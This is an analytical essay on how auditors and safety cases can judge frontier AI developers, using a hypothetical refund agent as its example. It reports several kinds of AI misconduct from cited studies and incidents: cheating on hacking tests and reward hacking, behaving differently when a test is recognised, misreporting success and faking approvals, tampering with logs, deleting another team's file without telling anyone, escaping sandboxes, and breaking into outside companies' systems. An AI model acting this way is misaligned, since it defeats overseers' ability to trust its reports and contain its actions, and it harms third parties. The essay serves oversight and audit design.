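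Secrecy can also protect a company from embarrassment. A review showing that the company knew of a danger may help someone sue, so the company may prefer to hire a law firm, whose findings can be legally privileged. Privilege may encourage staff to answer frankly, but it also lets the company keep the findings from customers and courts. Employees may also withhold information because they fear their managers or because a delayed release would lower the value of their shares. Homewood and colleagues recommend private interviews and protection for whistleblowers. A reviewer who asks several engineers the same question separately is also more likely to notice when one answer differs.

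Money is a smaller obstacle for the largest companies. On the day of the accord, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in new funding, and a $1 million review would be 0.003% of that. The cost would be a greater burden for smaller developers, which may need a narrower review.

People with the skills to audit frontier AI developers are scarce. Homewood and colleagues rate the Big Four highly for compliance work and for handling secrets, but low for knowledge of frontier AI. Model evaluation firms have deep technical knowledge but no experience of compliance reviews. Combining the two makes sense, provided one firm takes responsibility for the conclusion. Otherwise, each may assume that the other has checked something neither has, such as a hacking test or the model version it was run on.

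If all six signatories hire by 31 December, they will compete for the same few specialists, many of whom these companies already pay to evaluate models. An evaluator who designed part of Ostrand's hacking test last year should not review whether Ostrand tests properly. At AAL-2, Brundage and colleagues call for waiting periods and for auditors with varied sources of income, and at AAL-3 they want someone other than the developer to pay the auditor. The accord contains none of these conditions, but a developer could adopt them in its contract with the auditor and publish the terms.

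## What evidence about controls shows about an AI system's behaviour

Saying that Ostrand's safety controls work is a much smaller claim than saying that its models are safe. If an outside auditor reports that the controls work, customers such as Tarnwick will probably take this to mean that the models are safe. Tarnwick's own billing agent is a simple case that shows the difference.

Suppose Tarnwick's auditor tests all 240 of the year's releases and finds no exceptions. Each version passed its evaluation, an authorised person approved it, and the fingerprints match. The auditor can conclude that the release control operated effectively all year. To conclude that the agent also handles refunds correctly, a reader has to assume five more things:

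- The control addresses the real hazard.
- The control is strong enough.
- The tests resemble real use.
- The system has not changed since the tests.
- The system acts the same way during a test as it does with customers.

### Wrong refunds with perfect records

The release control protects customers from untested changes, but it can't stop refunds from going wrong when there is no new release. For example, if a phone company's billing system starts exporting some invoices twice, the agent will find two charges for the same month and refund one, as its instructions require.

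The pass mark may also be too low. Tarnwick accepts 95%, so if subscribers make 5,000 refund requests a month, a version that only just passes could mishandle about 250 of them even though the approver followed the policy.

Tarnwick's staff wrote the test conversations in complete sentences, with one question per conversation. A real subscriber might type "charged twice??", attach a blurred photo of a bank statement and argue for ten minutes when the agent refuses. An agent that gives the right first answer may give in after the fifth message, and no test conversation lasted that long.

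The agent's surroundings can change too. If the phone company cuts its refund period from 30 days to 14 without telling Tarnwick, the agent will keep paying refunds under the 30-day rule. Tarnwick's change log would not record this change, just as it would not record an unannounced update from the model supplier.

Financial auditors have little experience with the last assumption, because an invoice stays the same whoever looks at it. They do know that people may take more care when someone is watching. A language model could also change its behaviour in response to signs of a test, such as forty consecutive subscribers named "Test User".

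### Controls that operate but are too weak

A written instruction is one of the easiest controls to apply to an AI system. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested how well such instructions prevent cheating by 22 frontier models on 23 hacking exercises, in which a model proves that it has broken into a system by finding a hidden piece of text called a flag. With no instruction about cheating, the models cheated at a rate of 33.0%, for example by searching the internet for a published solution. The rate fell to 8.5% under the strictest instruction, which listed the forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Eight models still passed some exercises by cheating, and four models cheated more in response to a prompt against it.

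An auditor who checked whether every prompt contained the instruction would have found no exceptions. The control was worth having because it removed about three-quarters of the cheating, but the auditor's result would have been the same if the control had removed all of the cheating or none.

Under the study's original conditions, the models passed 41.5% of the exercises on average but only 26.1% honestly. An evaluation report that counted all the passes could therefore be genuine, correctly dated and linked to the right version, and still greatly overstate the model's ability. Kouremetis separated the two figures by auditing all 1,518 attempts individually.

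A control that catches nearly every instance of a behaviour may still not prevent it. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems in which one test was faulty, so only code written to fool the test could pass it. The instructions forbade such code, and an honest agent could report the fault instead. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the submissions and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. An auditor would rate the reviewer's operating effectiveness as excellent. But the rejected cheats stayed in a shared record, and 59 of the 172 agents that read it then cheated.

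### What 3,000 clean tests can establish

Tests of the agent itself are more direct evidence than approval records. Suppose Tarnwick runs 3,000 test conversations and the agent handles every one correctly. The formula for a clean sample of approvals also works here:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/3,000) ≈ 0.1%

Tarnwick can rule out, at 95% confidence, a failure rate above about 0.1%, or 1,000 wrong answers in a million conversations. The true rate may be far lower, but these tests cannot establish that. To lower the bound to ten wrong answers in a million, Tarnwick would need about 300,000 tests without a failure. It would have to repeat them for the next version unless it could show that the change made no difference.

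The calculation also assumes that each test is a random draw from real conversations. Suppose 4% of real conversations concern a subscriber who switched plans mid-month, and the agent gets 10% of these wrong. Its overall failure rate is then 0.4%. If the test writers never thought of plan switches, all 3,000 tests could pass, and the calculated upper bound would be a quarter of the true rate. More tests of the same kind would make the error worse, because the bound would fall while the failure rate stayed at 0.4%.

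Repetition causes a similar problem. If the 3,000 tests were 100 conversations in 30 wordings each, they might support a bound of only about 3%, or 30,000 cases in a million.

Tarnwick can deal with both problems by drawing tests at random from last month's real conversations, with names and account numbers removed. This sample would still leave out people who set out to cheat the agent. Once a fraudster finds a sentence that produces a refund, thousands of others can copy it, and a request that appeared in one conversation in a million last month could appear in one in a hundred next month. A sample of past conversations can't put a limit on that increase. Deliberate attacks, such as those in AIUC-1's quarterly tests, are better suited to finding such sentences, but the share of attacks that succeed doesn't estimate how often the agent fails with ordinary subscribers.

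### Behaviour that varies while the records look the same

Two models from the same developer can behave differently even if much the same people and procedures produced them, so Tarnwick has reason to check each one. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen cheated in 18.6% of runs and its Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, although the tracker's reports on them are dated only six days apart. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8%.

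The percentages are averages over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one in which an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report this. Models in the same family may differ in size and purpose, so the gap between Hydrogen and Neon is not evidence that Google neglected a control. The 25 scenarios are also too few to predict how either model would treat a phone company's subscribers. Still, a customer who had only process records for the two models could not have predicted which one cheated more than twice as often.

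Vaid's study found larger differences within a single model. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing any teammate's work. Vaid traced the increase to one sentence telling teams that the system would accept any code that passed the visible tests. When Vaid gave that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that did not receive it.

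Tarnwick's version 6.13 also differed from 6.12 by only one reworded line. Vaid's result shows that nobody can judge an edit's effect by its length, so the engineer had little reason to assume the old evaluation still applied.

A model's behaviour can also change without any edit to the model. When agents saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in the shared record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. The model and the rule against cheating were the same in both groups. If Tarnwick let several copies of its agent read one another's case notes, one copy's improper refund could lead the others to issue similar ones, even if every fingerprint matched the tested version. An evaluation of a single copy with no notes would not detect this.

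Vaid's results varied widely between models and settings. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Warnings from honest agents also reduced cheating. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat when nobody objected, but only 12 after one warning and 2 after two. The study is strong evidence that an agent's surroundings can change its behaviour. However, every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the study is weak evidence about how often this happens in a business like Tarnwick's.

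### Tests that a model may recognise

Current models can sometimes recognise that they are being tested, and researchers are still working out how much this changes their behaviour. A model that recognises a test might still handle refunds as it would for real customers. But if it behaves better in tests, a clean test result would be a poor guide for auditors to its behaviour with customers.

OpenAI's investigation of a July 2026 incident, described in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), found that agents' beliefs about a test affected what they did. Some agents that had already found the flag in a hacking exercise had read the exercise's published grading code and believed that the grader would also check how they had found it. They kept attacking another company's systems for days to satisfy this check, which OpenAI's own version of the grader did not include.

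Asking a model about its behaviour provides limited evidence. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five frontier models tested by Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, cheated on hacking tasks, and most would not admit it when asked. An agent's answer about its own conduct is no better evidence than the release manager's, and auditors already rank inquiry as their weakest method.

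Tarnwick can reduce the problem by making test accounts look like real ones and mixing the tests into ordinary traffic. It can also have staff grade a random sample of real conversations every week. If the agent fails 0.1% of tests but 1% of the sampled conversations, Tarnwick would not immediately know whether the tests were too easy or the agent had recognised them, but it should not rely on the 0.1% figure in either case.

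### Records that agents write themselves

Agents increasingly carry out controls as well as being subject to them. If a coding agent prepares Tarnwick's releases, it may also produce the evidence the auditor examines. In a study for the research organisation Transluce, *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions. About 2% contained a severe case of an agent evading monitoring, and about 2% a severe case of an agent misrepresenting its success. Some agents merged code into the main version without authorisation or falsely claimed that a review agent had approved it. Another removed a test it had failed to convert and then reported the conversion as complete.

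A sample of 25 has about a 60% chance of missing a problem that occurs 2% of the time, but that rate still matters to a company with hundreds of releases a year. The auditor therefore needs approval entries created through the reviewer's own login, in a record the coding agent cannot write to.

The agents in the July incident went further. METR and Redwood Research, another organisation that studies AI risk, investigated their behaviour independently. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents tried to tamper with logs as part of their efforts to make a scoring program accept their cheats.

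### Agents that left their test environments

OpenAI's incident began during training. The company ran agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that limit what a program can reach, and for many tasks it turned off internet access and communication between agents. The agents could still fetch software packages from an internal service called Artifactory. In May they began leaving messages for one another there, and they found a way to make the service send internet requests for them. An auditor who checked only whether internet access was off could have found the setting as OpenAI described it.

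An internal team noticed some of this in late May, but the people who later led the response did not learn how significant it was. In early July the agents used Artifactory so heavily that it crashed. The security team closed one route, removed exposed passwords and rebuilt the service, and OpenAI resumed its hacking evaluations. Staff had responded to the outage and the security hole they knew about, but had not understood that agents were escaping isolation. By 8 July the agents had a new message board.

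Over the next few days the agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the exercises. Greenblatt estimates that about 1,200 agents used the unauthorised channel between 7 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. An alert at OpenAI led to an investigation on 19 July, and the company connected the two events the next day.

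Anthropic then searched its own records and disclosed, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Axios (2026) reports in *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* that the earliest incidents happened in April, during exercises run with an outside testing partner. Paganini (2026), in *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations*, attributes the incidents to a misconfigured test and adds that the three models involved each behaved differently once there was evidence that the targets were real.

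Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs to find these three incidents. If each involved a single run, a random sample of 3,000 runs would have had about a 94% chance of missing all three. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, Anthropic would have had to read about 89,000 runs. Sampling works well for controls that fail 5% of the time, but to find rare and serious behaviour, a company usually has to search everything.

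Some of the controls were missing or faulty. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* acknowledges that the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. The company also needed a process for verifying that a sandbox was sealed. An auditor could have asked for the record of that check in April and learned that there wasn't one. At OpenAI, an auditor could have picked a few staff observations from May and traced each to the person responsible for acting on it.

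Whether the incidents discredit any certificate or SOC 2 report depends on which documents each company held at the time and whether those documents covered research and evaluation systems. OpenAI reported that the events did not affect customer data or how its products worked, so a clean report on those products could have been correct.

### The case for control evidence, and Power's objection

Evidence about behaviour is hard to use without evidence about controls. Even 3,000 well-chosen tests are of little use if someone can edit the agent the next day without leaving a record. Fingerprints and approval records link the test results to the agent that customers are using, and access reviews show who could have changed the agent after testing.

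Records also make it possible to correct mistakes. Anthropic could find out what its models had done in April because it still had the transcripts in July. When Tarnwick discovers a wrong refund, its audit trail can identify the system version, the other customers affected and the person who approved the release, none of which a high score on a behavioural test would show. Tarnwick can then repay those customers and fix the cause.

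Many failures also come from ordinary neglect. Someone attaches an old report, never tests whether a sandbox is sealed, or leaves a worrying observation with the wrong team. Auditors are good at finding such lapses, and can do so without predicting what a language model will do next.

Some controls restrict behaviour directly. If Tarnwick's payment system rejects any refund above $200, the agent cannot pay $5,000 however badly it misreads a complaint. Good evidence that the limit works therefore also shows that this harm is unlikely. The OpenAI incident is a reason to test such barriers with a capable agent trying to get past them, since an agent may find a route the designers overlooked.

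Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, made the best-known argument on the other side in *The Audit Society* (1997). He observed the spread of auditing through British public life and argued that auditors often check an organisation's systems of control instead of the work itself, because those systems leave records to inspect. Organisations then reshape their work to produce such records. The audit may reassure the public without showing much about the quality of a hospital or university.

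Tarnwick could easily follow this pattern. An auditor can verify in a minute that each of 240 releases has an approval, but needs days and some expertise to judge whether the evaluation covers the complaints that subscribers make. If the auditor only asks about approvals, Tarnwick's managers will spend their money on approvals. Auditors gave mostly favourable opinions on how online platforms handle systemic risk, and many checked for a documented process, which fits Power's description well.

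Power's criticism is weaker when the auditor repeats the work. An auditor who independently grades 100 refunds, or plants 20 wrong ones in a reviewer's queue, is checking the quality of decisions. The criticism is therefore a better reason to choose such tests over inspecting paperwork than to give up on audit.

### Joining both kinds of evidence in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Its writer begins with a specific claim, divides it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. For Tarnwick, the main claim might be that version 7.4 is safe enough to handle refunds of up to $200 for phone companies' subscribers. "Our agent is safe" would be too vague for evidence to settle.

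Part of Tarnwick's case might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence about behaviour | Evidence about controls |
|---|---|---|
| The agent mishandles fewer than 1 in 500 ordinary conversations | No failures in 3,000 tests drawn at random from last month's conversations | The fingerprint of the tested version matches the one in use |
| No conversation can cost more than $200 in wrong payments | Testers tried to obtain larger or repeated refunds and failed | The payment system enforces the limit, and only two people can change it |
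| Tarnwick notices a rise in errors within a week | Staff caught 19 of 20 wrong refunds planted in their sample | Records of each weekly check, and of what staff did about the results |

The first two rows together give a limit on wrong payments that neither gives alone. The tests show that at most about 1,000 ordinary conversations in a million go wrong, and the payment control limits the cost of each to $200, so wrong payments should not exceed about $200,000 per million conversations. Because Tarnwick has written the argument down, a reader can see that it leaves out organised fraud and puts no limit on the harm to subscribers whom the agent wrongly refuses.

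An accountant could give reasonable assurance that the records in the last column are genuine and complete, but someone who understands language models should judge whether 3,000 conversations from last month are a fair guide to next month. If the supplier updates the model, the first claim lapses until Tarnwick repeats the tests, even if every record is still genuine and complete.

OpenAI has begun to apply safety cases to frontier models. In September 2026, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The company called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because new abilities can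 emerge as models improve.

OpenAI's policy *Managing frontier AI risk* followed on 18 November. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 summarised it in detail in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and again before public release. The review covers both the model and the safeguards around it, and OpenAI may stop training or withhold a model if the evidence falls short. In the table, "alignment" means that the model itself behaves as its developers intend.

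| Stage | Main protection | Some of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Research, in isolated environments | Isolation and monitoring | Attempts by OpenAI's strongest models to break out |
| Use by staff, outside isolation | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring | Tests for evading restrictions, and replays of past coding sessions |
| Public release | Alignment, classifiers and later investigation | Further safety evaluations, tests by outsiders for the most capable models, and a review of warnings from staff use |

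Under the policy, the argument for safety during research must rest mainly on isolation and monitoring, because alignment alone cannot yet be trusted to prevent harm. Once staff use a model for real work, it can reach the internet, internal messages and the company's source code. Isolation then offers much less protection, so OpenAI needs better evidence about the model's behaviour before allowing such use.

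On 20 September, an agent in training got past its isolation through a flaw in the system that looks up internet addresses, and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to look at it three minutes later, but the work did not stop for another two and a half hours. These timings show a reviewer that detection was fast and the response slow, whereas a control list might state only that monitoring was in place. OpenAI has since built a central system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, which an outsider could test by timing it.

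Safety cases are prone to bias because their writers usually want to conclude that the system is safe. Someone at OpenAI who needs a model approved by Friday may look harder for evidence that supports approval than for reasons to withhold it. An internal advisory group may examine approval decisions and a board committee oversees them, but both are part of the organisation that wants to release the model.

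OpenAI has also started to bring in outside assessors. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published two days before the policy, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire (which studies the inner workings of models) as the first groups to assess OpenAI's models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The arrangements include disclosure of conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and a procedure for disputes. These groups could make the safety cases much more credible if OpenAI lets them choose which claims to challenge and publish the ones that fail.
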